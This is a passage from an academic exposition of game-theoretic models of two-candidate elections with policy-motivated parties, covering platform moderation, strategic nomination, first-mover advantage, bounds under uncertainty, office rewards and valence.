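Candidates who adjust step by step would not end up at 0.38. If L starts at the old equilibrium, φ moves it from 0.4 to 0.41, then to 0.425, and further right each time until it reaches a higher equilibrium. Vives and Vravosinos describe this as a general property of games with strategic complementarities. After a parameter rises, best responses lead from any old equilibrium to a new one that is at least as high. They also cite Federico Echenique's 2002 result that an equilibrium is unstable if it changes continuously with the parameter but does not rise with it. So the wrong-way equilibria matter little in practice if the candidates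 learn by responding to each other.

### Moderation and the expected policy

Does a more moderate platform for L also mean a more right-wing policy on average? For x to the left of y, the expected policy is

P(x, y) = F(m)x + [1 − F(m)]y.

When L moves right, it affects the expected policy in two opposite ways. L would carry out a policy further to the right if it won, which moves the expected policy right. But L also wins more often, which moves the expected policy left because L's policy is to the left of R's. Suppose again that the median voter's position is uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 0.8, with R at 0.7.

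| L's platform | L's chance of winning | Expected policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.525 |
| 0.2 | 42% | 0.492 |
| 0.316 | 51% | 0.503 |

If L moderates its platform from 0 to 0.2, the expected policy moves left. A candidate with an ideal point of 0 would therefore do better by moderating than by standing at 0. With quadratic loss, this candidate's best response is 0.316, and moderating any further from there moves the expected policy right.

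Rodríguez and Zambrano prove in their Theorem 2 that if y is to the right of t_L, x is a best response to y, and x' is to the right of x, then P(x', y) is greater than P(x, y). The case where x' is at y or to its right is immediate, because neither platform is to the left of y. They prove the case where x' is between x and y by contradiction.

- Suppose that moving from x to x' does not raise the expected policy. Writing P(x, y) as y − F(m)(y − x), and m' for the midpoint between x' and y, this means that F(m')(y − x') ≥ F(m)(y − x).
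- Since u is strictly concave and x' is between x and y, L keeps more than a proportional share of its gain from winning: u(x') − u(y) > [(y − x')/(y − x)]·[u(x) − u(y)].
- Multiply both sides by F(m') and use the first inequality. The result is F(m')[u(x') − u(y)] > F(m)[u(x) − u(y)].
- L would then do better at x' than at x, so x would not be a best response.

The reason is that L is risk-averse, and moderating reduces risk by bringing the two possible policies closer together. L therefore stops moderating only where going further would make the expected policy worse for L. Rodríguez and Zambrano compare this to a monopolist, who never produces so much that cutting output would both raise revenue and reduce costs.

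The proof uses only the concavity of L's payoff and the fact that a more moderate platform wins more often, not single crossing or log-supermodularity. With linear loss, L's expected loss is the distance between the expected policy and its ideal point if neither platform is to the left of that point. L then chooses the platform that minimizes the expected policy, which is 0.2 in the example. If L's payoff is strictly concave, L chooses a more moderate platform than that.

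### From ideal points to the expected policy

The two theorems together show that the expected policy does not fall when either ideal point rises, as long as we compare smallest equilibria with smallest, or largest with largest. Let (x, y) be the equilibrium before the change and (x', y') the one after it, with both platforms at least as far right. Then

P(x, y) ≤ P(x', y) ≤ P(x', y').

The first inequality holds because x is L's best response to y, so a move right by L raises the expected policy. The second holds because y' is R's best response to x', so by the mirror image of Theorem 2, the expected policy would be lower if R stood anywhere to the left of y'. The chain uses L's old best response and R's new one, and it holds whether t_L, t_R or both have changed. The same argument shows that, among the equilibria of a single game, those with platforms further right have a higher expected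 policy.

In the baseline example, L's move from 0.25 to 0.291 raises the expected policy from 0.500 to 0.511, and R's move from 0.75 to 0.764 then raises it further to 0.515. The expected policy therefore moves by only about 15 per cent of the 0.1 shift in the ideal point. Much of the effect is offset because L wins more often.

All this depends on candidates being able to make binding promises. Those who cannot may be stuck at their platforms even though moderating would bring the expected policy closer to their ideal point.

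### Choosing a nominee

A more extreme L makes R more moderate, which gives a party a reason to choose a nominee who does not share its views. Suppose the left party's ideal point is 0.1 and R's is 1. The party chooses a nominee, R sees the nominee's preferences, and the two candidates then choose platforms as before.

| | Nominee at 0.1 | Nominee at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nominee's platform | 0.291 | 0.250 |
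| R's platform | 0.764 | 0.750 |
| Nominee's chance of winning | 52.8% | 50.0% |
| Party's expected loss | 0.2275 | 0.2225 |

The party does better with the more extreme nominee, even though this nominee is less likely to win and offers a platform further from what the party would choose. If R had stayed at 0.764, the switch would have raised the party's expected loss to 0.2287. But R moves toward the party's ideal point, and the loss falls to 0.2225.

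A general argument shows when this works. Let p be the party's ideal point and t the nominee's. A small change in t affects the party through the nominee's platform x and through R's platform y. If the nominee shares the party's ideal point, x is already the party's own best response to R, so a small change in x has no first-order effect on the party's payoff. Economists call this the envelope theorem. Only the effect through R is left:

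s_R · (dx/dt) · (effect on the party of a move right by R).

That last effect could have either sign, because moving right loses R votes but makes its policy worse for the party if R wins. Let the party's payoff from policy be u and R's be v, both smooth and strictly concave. Per unit of R's move, the party gains f(m)[u(x) − u(y)]/2 from R's lost votes and loses [1 − F(m)]|u′(y)| from the worse policy.

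- Since y is R's best response, f(m)[v(y) − v(x)]/2 = [1 − F(m)]v′(y).
- Between the platforms, v is flattest at y, so v(y) − v(x) is greater than v′(y)(y − x). It follows that f(m)/2 is less than [1 − F(m)]/(y − x).
- Between the platforms, u is steepest at y, so u(x) − u(y) is less than |u′(y)|(y − x).
- Multiplying these two inequalities shows that the benefit is less than the cost.

The party therefore always loses if R moves right from its equilibrium platform. If dx/dt is positive, the best direction to depart from a like-minded nominee depends only on how R responds. The party gains from a nominee slightly more extreme than itself if R's response rises with L's platform, and from one slightly more moderate if R's response falls. If R does not respond, as with linear loss and uniform beliefs, the party has no first-order gain from moving in either direction.

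### When both parties choose strategically

R's party can do the same, and then both parties may end up worse off. Suppose the parties' ideal points are 0.1 and 0.9, the median voter's ideal point is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and nominees' ideal points must also lie between 0 and 1. If each party nominates someone who shares its ideal point, the platforms are 0.278 and 0.722 and each party's expected loss is 0.209. These nominations are not an equilibrium, but it is an equilibrium for the parties to nominate candidates with ideal points 0 and 1, whose platforms are 0.25 and 0.75. Each party's expected loss then rises to 0.2225, and neither can reduce it by switching to a moderate nominee alone.

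Faulí-Oller, Ok and Ortuño-Ortín (2003), in *Delegation and polarization of platforms in political competition*, analyse this two-stage game in general. They assume that risk aversion falls with distance. If the median voter's position is uniformly distributed, both parties nominate candidates more radical than themselves in any equilibrium, and the gap between the platforms is wider than if the parties competed directly.

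Strategic nomination can also hurt voters. If the parties are equally far from the centre of a symmetric electorate, and their nominees are too, it leaves the expected policy unchanged but makes the outcome riskier. Faulí-Oller and colleagues conclude that every voter is then worse off, because all voters are risk-averse.

For other electorates with F and 1 − F log-concave, they prove that at least one nominee is more radical than their party. By the slope conditions from an earlier section, L's response can slope downward only where the density is falling at the midpoint, and R's only where it is rising. Both responses can't slope downward at once, so at least one party faces a rival who will move toward its side if it nominates a radical.

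The other party may prefer a moderate. Faulí-Oller and colleagues compute equilibria for parties with ideal points of 0.25 and 0.935, a loss equal to distance raised to the power 1.2, and a series of electorates, each further right than the last.

| Average position of the median voter | Left party's nominee | Right party's nominee | Platforms | Platforms if parties compete directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
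| 0.61 | 0.231 | 0.999 | 0.390 and 0.859 | 0.391 and 0.847 |
| 0.80 | 0.282 | 0.943 | 0.660 and 0.926 | 0.657 and 0.921 |
| 0.87 | 0.236 | 0.936 | 0.757 and 0.934 | 0.757 and 0.933 |

In the middle row, the left party nominates a moderate. The right party's nominee has a 59 per cent chance of winning, and the density is rising at the midpoint. This nominee's loss is about 1.75 times as steep at the rival's platform as at their own, slightly below the 1.80 needed for a rising response. The nominee therefore moves slightly to the left when the left party's candidate is more moderate.

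A more radical nominee can offer a less radical platform. In the bottom row, the left party's nominee is more radical than the party but offers a platform slightly further right than the party would have, at 0.7574 instead of 0.7569. The right party has also chosen a more radical nominee, and the left nominee's response to that rival moves the platform right by more than their own ideal point moves it left.

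The differences in the table are mostly small. The model treats each party as a single person with one ideal point and ignores primaries. Faulí-Oller and colleagues found an equilibrium in nominations in each electorate they computed, but they do not prove that one always exists. The model also assumes that the rival can observe the nominee's preferences, because R makes no concession to a radical nominee it mistakes for a moderate. They consider this assumption realistic for well-known politicians.

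### Moving first

A candidate who announces a platform before the rival can get the same concession without a radical nominee. When L moves first, it takes into account that R will respond, so the slope of its payoff becomes

(effect of x on L) + s_R · (effect of y on L).

At the simultaneous equilibrium, the first term is zero. If R's best response moves right as L's platform moves right, the second term is negative, because L is worse off when R moves right. L therefore gains by announcing a platform closer to its own ideal point.

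Redmond, in *Incumbent-Challenger Versus Open Seat Elections in a Spatial Model of Political Competition*, uses this to compare elections in which an incumbent must take a position first with open-seat elections, in which both candidates choose at the same time. With two equally able candidates, the model is the baseline example on a line from −1 to 1. The results below are on the baseline scale, with L as the incumbent.

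| | Simultaneous choice | L moves first |
|---|---|---|
| L's platform | 0.25 | 0 |
| R's platform | 0.75 | 0.667 |
| L's chance of winning | 50% | 33% |
| Expected policy | 0.500 | 0.444 |
| L's expected loss | 0.3125 | 0.296 |
| R's expected loss | 0.3125 | 0.407 |

L makes no concession and loses two elections out of three, but still gains because R moderates. An incumbent who also valued office for its own sake would have to weigh this gain against the lower chance of winning, and might well not go so far.

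The party with an ideal point of 0.1 would also stand at its ideal point if it could move first. R would respond with 0.7, and the party's expected loss would be 0.216, lower than with either of the nominees above. To get the same two platforms through a nomination, the party would need a nominee with an ideal point of −0.8, far beyond the left end of the line. Choosing a nominee is a weaker form of moving first because the nominee still responds to R.

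Redmond also lets the candidates differ in valence, meaning qualities such as competence and integrity that voters value whatever the policy. Voters then don't divide at the midpoint, because some who are slightly closer to the weaker candidate vote for the stronger one. On Redmond's scale, a voter at one end of the line loses 4 from a policy at the other end. An incumbent with a valence advantage of 0.5 has a 57 per cent chance of winning, compared with 69 per cent in an open-seat election. Moving first still helps the incumbent slightly, reducing the expected loss from 1.10 to 1.06.

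The model also implies that a challenger's party that cares only about policy could prefer a weak nominee, even one certain to lose, over one as able as the incumbent. A larger valence advantage leads the incumbent to moderate, because voters pay more attention to valence when the platforms are close. At an advantage of about 1.37, the incumbent is certain to win but stands so near the centre that the challenger's policy loss is only 1.37, compared with an expected loss of 1.63 if the candidates had equal valence.

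## Bounds from partial knowledge of ideal points and voters

The iteration in an earlier section starts from exact ideal points. A survey of party members or a voting record may place a candidate's ideal point only within a range. Even then, monotone responses limit the positions the candidates can take.

Suppose t_L and t_R each lie in an interval, and L's interval is entirely to the left of R's. If strict single crossing and strict log-supermodularity hold for every ideal point in the intervals, every equilibrium lies between the smallest equilibrium of the game with both ideal points at their lower ends and the largest equilibrium of the game with both at their upper ends.

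These bounds follow from the comparative statics of the previous section. Raising the ideal points from their lower ends to their true values cannot move either platform in the smallest equilibrium to the left, and no equilibrium of the true game is to the left of its smallest one. The upper bound follows from the same argument with the directions reversed. Finding both bounds therefore requires solving only two games, however many combinations of ideal points are possible.

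In the baseline example, let t_L be anywhere from 0 to 0.1 and t_R anywhere from 0.9 to 1. Each game has one equilibrium.

| Ideal points | L's platform | R's platform | Gap | L's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.9 | 0.236 | 0.709 | 0.472 | 47.2% |
| 0 and 1 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 50% |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.278 | 0.722 | 0.444 | 50% |
| 0.1 and 1 | 0.291 | 0.764 | 0.472 | 52.8% |

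The top and bottom rows give bounds of 0.236 to 0.291 for L's platform and 0.709 to 0.764 for R's. The two middle rows fall inside these bounds, as they should. Without monotone responses, we would know only that the platforms lie between the ideal points with L on the left, so L could be at 0.6 and R at 0.7. The expected policy also rises with both ideal points, so it must be between 0.485 and 0.515.

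The bounds on the two platforms are exact, but not every pair within them is possible. For example, L at 0.236 and R at 0.764 are both within the bounds, but the gap between them is 0.528, and the gap never exceeds 0.5. As before, the gap narrows when t_L rises, and by the same reasoning it widens when t_R rises. It is therefore largest for ideal points of 0 and 1, and smallest for 0.1 and 0.9.

Better information about one candidate helps predict both platforms. If t_L is known to be exactly 0.1, the width of the range for L's platform shrinks from 0.055 to 0.014, and the width for R's shrinks from 0.055 to 0.042.

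Log-supermodularity matters here as much as single crossing. In the earlier election with three equilibria, L's platform in the largest equilibrium is about 0.65 when t_L is −1.5 and about 0.62 when t_L is −1.4. Someone who knew only that t_L was between these values would calculate an upper bound of 0.62 from t_L = −1.4 and wrongly exclude the equilibrium at 0.65.

### When the voters' position is uncertain too

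The same method works if we are unsure where the distribution F is centred, as long as F and 1 − F are log-concave. If the distribution shifts right while the platforms stay fixed, the midpoint is further left relative to the voters. Log-concavity of F means that a step to the right now raises L's chance of winning by a larger percentage than before, so L's best response moves right. Log-concavity of 1 − F means that R loses a smaller percentage of its chance by moving right, so R's best response also moves right. With monotone responses, both equilibrium platforms then move right.

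Suppose the median voter's position is uniform over an interval of length 1 whose centre could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55. If the ideal points are known to be 0 and 1, L's platform is between 0.226 and 0.276 and R's is between 0.724 and 0.774, so each platform moves about half as far as the centre does.

If the ideal points are also uncertain, as in the table, the ranges become 0.213 to 0.313 for L and 0.687 to 0.787 for R. Each range is exactly 0.1 wide because the voters and both ideal points all move right by 0.1 from the lowest case to the highest. Their relative positions stay the same, so the candidates' positions also move right by 0.1.

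Uncertainty about the spread of F is harder to handle this way. When the candidates know less about the median voter, L tends to move left and R to move right, so the old and new equilibria can't be ranked in the order used so far. Polarisation causes the same difficulty. A fall in t_L pushes both platforms left and a rise in t_R pushes both right, so when they happen together, the theorem about smallest and largest equilibria does not give the net effect.

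### Polarisation in a symmetric election

Bernhardt and colleagues answer both questions for symmetric elections. As before, the density is smooth and symmetric around 0, the ideal points are −ψ and ψ, and w(d) is a party's payoff from a policy at distance d. The platforms are −h and h, where h is each platform's distance from the centre.

The midpoint is then 0 and each party wins half the time. For parties that care only about policy, R's first-order condition from the previous section simplifies to

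w′(ψ − h) / [w(ψ + h) − w(ψ − h)] = f(0).

Their Proposition 4 states that there is exactly one symmetric equilibrium and that, without a reward for office, this equation determines it. The payoff must be strictly concave, and the density must satisfy the weakened form of log-concavity described earlier, which ensures that a solution is a best response. As h rises, R's loss gets less steep at its own platform and the gain from winning grows, so the equation's left side falls and equals f(0) at only one value of h.

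By the proposition, the platforms also move apart when f(0), the density at the centre, falls or, under assumption A2, when the ideal points move apart. No other feature of the electorate appears in the equation, so the rest of the distribution affects only whether the solution is an equilibrium.

With quadratic loss, the steepness at R's platform is 2(ψ − h), and the gain from winning is (ψ + h)² − (ψ − h)² = 4ψh. The equation becomes

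2(ψ − h) = 4ψh·f(0), so h = ψ / [1 + 2ψf(0)].

In the baseline example ψ is 0.5 and f(0) is 1, so h is 0.25, which gives the familiar platforms of 0.25 and 0.75. Another way to write the formula is

1/h = 1/ψ + 2f(0).

Since both terms on the right are positive, h is less than both ψ and 1/(2f(0)). The gap between the parties' platforms therefore stays below 1/f(0), however extreme the parties are.

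The formula also gives bounds when we know the spread only roughly. Suppose the median voter is uniform over an interval centred on 0.5, with a length between 0.8 and 1.25, and ψ is between 0.4 and 0.5. Then h ranges from 0.2, when the interval is shortest and the parties are most moderate, to about 0.278, when the interval is longest and the parties are most extreme. This puts L's platform between 0.222 and 0.3, and R's between 0.7 and 0.778.

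### The limit on divergence

Proposition 5 extends the limit to other loss functions. As ψ grows without bound, the gap between the platforms approaches 1/f(0). Besides the condition on the density, the result requires absolute risk aversion, w″/w′, to go to zero at large distances (assumption A3) and the loss to become arbitrarily steep. All power losses with an exponent above 1 meet both requirements. The limit is the same if the parties also value holding office, because a fixed reward becomes negligible next to their policy losses.

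We can derive the limit by holding the platforms at −h and h while the ideal points move away. R's ideal point is at distance ψ − h from its own platform and ψ + h from its rival's. The logarithm of the ratio of the loss function's steepness at these two distances is the integral of risk aversion between them. The distances are always 2h apart, and risk aversion goes to zero as they grow, so the integral goes to zero and the ratio approaches 1. R's loss is therefore almost linear between the platforms, so its gain from winning is approximately 2h times the steepness, and the equilibrium equation reduces to 1/(2h) = f(0) in the limit.

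This is the same gap as under linear loss, where the ideal points cancel out. Very extreme parties with quadratic loss behave almost as if their loss were linear, and moving their ideal points further apart hardly changes their platforms.

The table shows h when the median voter's position has a standard normal distribution, for which 1/(2f(0)) is 1.253. It compares quadratic loss with two loss functions that violate A3.

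| ψ | Quadratic loss | Loss e^d − 1 | Loss e^(d²) − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.556 | 0.627 | 0.359 |
| 2 | 0.770 | 0.627 | 0.283 |
| 10 | 1.114 | 0.627 | 0.098 |
| Limit | 1.253 | 0.627 | 0 |

With quadratic loss, increasing polarisation from 1 to 10 only doubles the distance between the platforms. With fourth-power loss, h approaches the same limit more slowly and is only 0.928 when ψ is 10. In the third column, risk aversion is constant and the ideal points have no effect. In the last column, risk aversion eventually rises with distance, and more extreme parties then fear defeat so much that their platforms converge.

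The limit depends on the density at the centre, so calculating it requires some idea of the distribution's shape as well as an estimate of the standard deviation. The limiting gap is 2.51 standard deviations for a normal distribution and 2.21 for a logistic distribution, which has a sharper peak.

Bernhardt and colleagues use the limit to compare policy-motivated parties with office-motivated ones, which would both stand at the centre. In their model, events during the campaign shift all voters' ideal points together, so voters benefit from a choice between two different platforms. With quadratic loss and a standard normal median, every voter does best when h is 0.798 and prefers divergence to convergence as long as h is below 1.596. Since h never reaches 1.253, voters are better off with policy-motivated parties, however extreme those parties are. The earlier argument that a wider gap only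 adds risk applies to voters whose ideal points stay fixed.

### Which bounds need monotone responses

The interval bounds at the start of this section need monotone responses because their derivation compares equilibria by following both candidates' reactions. Propositions 4 and 5 don't need monotone responses, since they rely on a first-order condition at one symmetric pair of platforms and on an assumption that ensures the solution to that condition is a best response.

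The difference matters when the candidates are nearly sure where the median voter is. In the earlier example, where the median is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, strict single crossing fails, so the interval bounds are not guaranteed to hold. But the normal distribution satisfies the condition in Proposition 4, and the formula correctly places the symmetric equilibrium at about 0.40 and 0.60.

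The first-order condition locates only symmetric equilibria. In the election with three equilibria, it finds the middle one and misses the other two. It is also of little use when one party is more extreme than the other or the electorate is off-centre. The interval bounds apply to such elections and cover every equilibrium.

### As uncertainty vanishes

Calvert found in *On the Role of Imperfect Information in Electoral Politics* (1980) that uncertainty keeps policy-motivated candidates apart. In a 1985 article, Calvert added that a little uncertainty causes only a little divergence. Rappaport (1999) cites this later finding to show that convergence is not a knife-edge result. Bernhardt and colleagues describe it as a continuity result and point out that Calvert gave no conditions for an equilibrium to exist or be unique.

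Roemer considers the model where β is the largest possible error in forecasting the vote share and the median voter's ideal point lies strictly between the parties' ideal points. He proves that both platforms approach the median as β goes to zero.

- In equilibrium, each party has some chance of winning. The predicted vote must therefore be within β of an even split, so the voter who is indifferent between the platforms approaches the median voter as β shrinks.
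- Either both platforms approach the median voter's ideal point, or they stay apart at two policies that the median voter likes equally.
- Suppose they stay apart. At least one party then wins no more than half the time. By moving slightly towards the median, it would gain a small lead in the predicted vote.
- Once β is smaller than that lead, the party is certain to win. It has replaced a gamble between its own policy and its rival's with a policy almost identical to its own. It would therefore deviate, so the platforms cannot stay apart.

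This argument does not use monotone responses either, which is fortunate, because they tend to fail as uncertainty shrinks.

For quadratic loss and a normal median, the formula shows how fast the platforms converge as the standard deviation falls. Only the ratio of ψ to the standard deviation matters, because multiplying both by the same number just changes the scale. The table's row for ψ = 10 therefore also applies to parties with ideal points of 0 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Each platform is 1.114 standard deviations, or about 0.056, from the centre. As the standard deviation goes to zero, this distance approaches 1.253 standard deviations, so halving a small standard deviation roughly halves the gap between the platforms.

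Roemer also computes equilibria for a model of income tax in which people work less when taxes are higher. One party represents a highly skilled worker whose ideal tax rate is zero, and the other represents the least skilled. The parties are unsure how skill is distributed, and S measures their uncertainty.

| S | Skilled party's tax rate | Unskilled party's tax rate | Median voter's ideal rate |
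|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.312 | 0.316 | 0.314 |
| 1 | 0.254 | 0.289 | 0.274 |
| 5 | 0.115 | 0.235 | 0.200 |
| 12 | 0.002 | 0.188 | 0.155 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.174 | 0.143 |

The last column is the ideal rate of the median voter in the middle of the range of possible skill distributions. As S falls, both parties approach it. Roemer concludes that divergence increases with uncertainty, which is true in the table until S reaches about 12. Beyond that, the skilled party stays at its ideal rate while the other party keeps lowering its rate. Changing S in this model also changes the average distribution of skill, so the table does not isolate the effect of uncertainty.

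Convergence theorems apply only if an equilibrium exists. Duggan warns that they can be vacuous, because the earlier example in which best responses jump and no equilibrium exists can be constructed even when the candidates are almost certain of the median voter's position. There is still an equilibrium in which the candidates choose platforms at random, and as uncertainty vanishes those platforms are almost always close to the median.

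### Parties that propose opposite extremes

Roemer uses a model of redistribution to argue that policy-motivated parties need not end up near the median. The government taxes all incomes at the same rate and divides the revenue equally. At a rate of 40 per cent, for example, each person keeps 60 per cent of their own income and receives 40 per cent of the mean income. Everyone with an income below the mean therefore prefers the higher of any two rates, and everyone with an income above it prefers the lower.

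The parties do not know who will turn out to vote, which in Roemer's illustration depends on the weather. The party with the higher tax rate wins if the median voter has a below-average income and loses otherwise. The probability of each outcome is fixed, whether the proposed rates are 0.4 and 0.6 or 0 and 1.

A concession therefore gains no votes. Roemer shows that in the only equilibrium, the party of the poor proposes a rate of 1 and the party of the rich proposes 0. In the terms used here, the median voter's ideal point is either 0 or 1, so the density at the midpoint is zero and the benefit of a concession disappears from L's first-order condition. The formula for quadratic loss gives the same result, since h approaches ψ as f(0) goes to zero.

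Roemer presents this as evidence against Calvert and others, who had claimed that policy-motivated candidates take positions close to those of office-motivated candidates. The example refutes that as a general claim but is compatible with the continuity result. Its uncertainty is usually large, since the median voter could be at either end of the line. Even with a 99 per cent chance that the median voter was poor, the platforms would remain at 0 and 1, although the rich party would almost never carry out its policy. Roemer's convergence theorem excludes this case by requiring the median voter's ideal point to be strictly between the parties' ideal points.

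A constant chance of winning is an extreme assumption, but Roemer describes a situation that approaches it. Suppose voters care about religion as well as taxes, and each party's religious position is fixed. The further apart these positions are, the less a change in tax rates affects anyone's vote. Roemer concludes that each party's tax proposal then moves towards its ideal point.

That conclusion is based only on the effect on votes. A party that cares about religion also has more to lose when its rival's religious position is farther from its own. If its loss on that issue is quadratic, like the voters', the gain from winning grows with the square of the distance between the positions, while the effect of taxes on votes shrinks only in proportion to that distance. The party may then concede more on taxes as the religious divide widens.

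## Games in which responses fall, jump or disappear

In the election game considered so far, candidates care only about policy, voters compare only distances, and the winner carries out the announced platform. Changing any of these assumptions can reverse the direction in which a best response moves, make it jump, or leave a candidate without one, even when the electorate and the loss function would not cause these problems on their own.

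### A prize for winning

Suppose L gains b from holding office, whatever the policy. L then maximises F(m)[u(x) − u(y) + b], and its marginal payoff from moving right is

f(m)[u(x) − u(y) + b]/2 + F(m)u′(x).

The prize gives L more reason to concede, but it doesn't change the condition under which L follows R, as long as the platforms are apart. At a best response, u(x) − u(y) + b = 2F(m)|u′(x)|/f(m), and the earlier derivation used only the right-hand side. The prize affects whether the condition holds only by bringing L closer to R. With strictly concave payoffs, L's loss is then more similar in steepness at the two platforms, so a falling density can violate the condition more easily.

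A prize makes a bigger difference where the platforms meet, because it can lead L to jump over R, which L never does without one. L may accept a slightly worse policy if the median voter is probably on the other side of R. In the baseline example with a prize of 0.2, L's best platform to the left of R is [√(4y² + 3b) − y]/3. If L jumps over R, it does best just to R's right, where it wins with probability 1 − y and gains almost nothing but the prize.

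| R's platform | L's best platform to the left of R | L's payoff there | L's payoff just to the right of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.238 | 0.097 | 0.120 |
| 0.45 | 0.246 | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| 0.70 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.060 |

When R is at 0.40, L wants to be just to the right of 0.40 but has no exact best response, because moving closer to 0.40 is always better. When R is at 0.45, L prefers 0.246. L's preferred platform therefore drops by almost 0.2 as R moves right past about 0.44, and then rises again.

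If both candidates value office equally, this drop doesn't affect the equilibrium. With a prize of 0.2 each, they stand at 0.3 and 0.7. If L jumped over R, it would have only a 30 per cent chance of winning, because R is on the far side of the median.

Bernhardt and colleagues work out how large a common prize must be to bring symmetric parties together. With ideal points at −ψ and ψ and loss given by w, both parties stand at the centre if

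b ≥ |w′(ψ)| / f(0).

Suppose R moves a short distance d to the right from the centre. R wins about half the time and then gains |w′(ψ)|d from the better policy, but its chance of winning falls by f(0)d/2, which lowers its expected payoff by b times that amount. In the baseline example the threshold for b is 1, which is also how much L would lose if the policy were R's ideal point instead of L's. Below the threshold, each platform is (1 − b)/4 from the centre.

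A prize could therefore control how far parties diverge. In the earlier example with quadratic loss and a standard normal median, where events during the campaign shift all voters together, every voter does best when each platform is 0.798 from the centre. If ψ is below about 2.2, the parties never diverge that far, and the best prize is zero. The equilibrium condition gives a best prize of about 5 when ψ is 5 and about 14 when ψ is 10, in units of squared distance. Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that the rewards of office should be greater in more polarised systems.

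That advice depends on why the parties are uncertain. *Power, ideology, and electoral competition* (Saporiti 2010) compares shifts in voters' preferences with errors in forecasting the vote. In the paper's model, both give the candidates the same chances of winning. But if the uncertainty comes from forecasting errors, voters' ideal points do not change, and every risk-averse voter prefers two equally office-motivated candidates to converge.

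### When one candidate wants office more

Candidates need not value office equally. Saporiti's example is Argentina, with a strongly ideological Radical Party and a Peronist movement interested mainly in power. Let the prizes be b_L and b_R, let both candidates have linear loss, and let the median voter's position be uniform between 0.5 − β and 0.5 + β. If neither candidate is at its ideal point and the platforms are apart, the first-order conditions give

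x = 0.5 − β + b_L/2 and y = 0.5 + β − b_R/2.

Neither platform depends on the other, as in the earlier examples with linear loss and uniform beliefs. Under quadratic loss the candidates do react to each other. Saporiti moves R's ideal point from 0.8 to 0.9, with L's at 0.2 and β at 0.25. R's platform moves from 0.545 to about 0.58, and L's follows from 0.455 to about 0.46. (These figures fit a prize of 0.2 for each candidate, not the 0.1 that Saporiti states.)

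With linear loss, the first-order conditions may give platforms that are not best responses. Suppose β is 0.25 and L's prize is 0.6, so that L stands at 0.55, on R's side of the centre. If R's prize is 0.2, R's first-order condition gives 0.65, where its expected gain is 0.09. Just to the left of L, R would win 60 per cent of the time, for an expected gain of 0.12, so R jumps over L. If R's prize is only 0.05, the first-order condition gives 0.725. R's expected gain is 0.051 there and only 0.03 if it jumps, so 0.55 and 0.725 are an equilibrium.

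Drouvelis, Saporiti and Vriend (2011), in *Political Motivations and Electoral Competition*, give the exact conditions for each outcome. The table below lists them for the case where L has the larger prize, and its last column applies them to prizes of 0.6 and 0.2, with ideal points of 0.2 and 0.9.

| Outcome | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the centre | 2β ≤ b_R | β up to 0.1 |
| Candidates randomise | b_R < 2β < (b_L − b_R)/2 + √(b_L·b_R) | β from 0.1 to 0.273 |
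| Both on R's side, apart | from there up to 2β < b_L | β from 0.273 to 0.3 |
| One on each side | 2β > b_L | β from 0.3 to 0.5 |

With equal prizes, the two middle rows disappear. Saporiti concludes that unequal motives, rather than office motives as such, remove the pure equilibrium. In the example with β at 0.25, L randomises over the range from about 0.521 to 0.55, and R chooses either from the same range or 0.65. Each has to be unpredictable because its rival would undercut any platform known in advance.

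### An advantage unrelated to policy

Valence can have a similar effect. Suppose voters have quadratic loss and value L's personal qualities at v more than R's. With x to the left of y, a voter at z prefers L if (z − y)² − (z − x)² + v is positive. Expanding the squares and dividing by 2(y − x) shows that L's supporters are the voters to the left of

(x + y)/2 + v / [2(y − x)].

The added term grows as the platforms get closer.

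If the candidates care only about winning, L should copy R, since every voter then prefers L. R's best platform is √v away from L, on whichever side offers the better chance of winning. When R is a distance g to the right of L, the dividing point is x + g/2 + v/(2g), which is lowest when g = √v. With the baseline electorate and v = 0.04, R's best distance is 0.2.

| L's platform | R's best response | R's chance of winning |
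|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 40% |
| 0.49 | 0.69 | 31% |
| 0.51 | 0.31 | 31% |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 40% |

R moves right one for one with L until L reaches the centre, and then jumps to the other side. No two platforms are best responses to each other. Karp, Schmidt and Streekstra prove this in *Electoral competition with endogenous leadership* (2024) for a model with a uniformly distributed median. L's best responses are the platforms close enough to R's to guarantee that L wins, and R never chooses a platform where L can be sure of winning. The exception is when L's advantage is so large that L always wins from the centre. Models of simultaneous choice with valence, such as Aragonès and Palfrey (2002), therefore usually have equilibria only in mixed strategies.

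Karp and colleagues regard this randomising as an artefact of simultaneous choice. If one candidate were about to pick a platform at random, the other would rather wait and respond to the result. When they let candidates choose when to announce, the stronger one typically goes first and the weaker one responds. If voters are sure that both would carry out their platforms, the leader takes the centre, which leaves R a 30 per cent chance of winning in the example above. If the winner may fail to change the status quo, a leader who is also more likely to succeed in changing it moves its platform towards the status quo.

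Copying is much less attractive to a candidate who cares about policy, because it means carrying out the rival's platform. Groseclose combined valence with policy and office motives in 2001. In the baseline example, L's gain from winning is (y − x)(y + x), so the extra v/[2(y − x)] chance of winning from its valence advantage is worth v(x + y)/2 to L. A prize of v for winning would be worth the same to L, who would receive it with probability (x + y)/2. For R, the valence disadvantage has the same effect as a prize of −v.

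If v is 0.125, the platforms are about 0.309 and 0.818, compared with 0.25 and 0.75 when the candidates are equally able. L, the favoured candidate, moves towards the centre, and R moves away from it. L wins 69 per cent of the time, as in Redmond's open-seat election, where the equivalent advantage is 0.5 because the line is twice as long. Each candidate's best response still rises with the rival's position, with a slope of about 0.29 for L and 0.41 for R.

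A large enough prize for winning brings back the incentive to copy. If L also valued office at 0.4, its best response to R at 0.818 would be about 0.60, the furthest platform from R at which L is certain to win. R would then have to move away to have any chance of winning.

Karp and colleagues describe work by Desai and Tyson from 2023 in which the candidates care only about policy and the weaker one moves closer to the centre, whereas in some other models the weaker candidate is the more extreme one. In Desai and Tyson's model, a candidate's strength also affects the probability that they carry out their platform if they win.

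### When both platforms shape the policy

Suppose the government enacts the average of the two platforms, whoever wins. L then wants (x + y)/2 to equal t_L, so its best response is

x = 2t_L − y.

If R moves right by 0.1, L moves left by 0.1 to cancel the effect. If L's ideal point moves, L still moves in the same direction, but twice as far.

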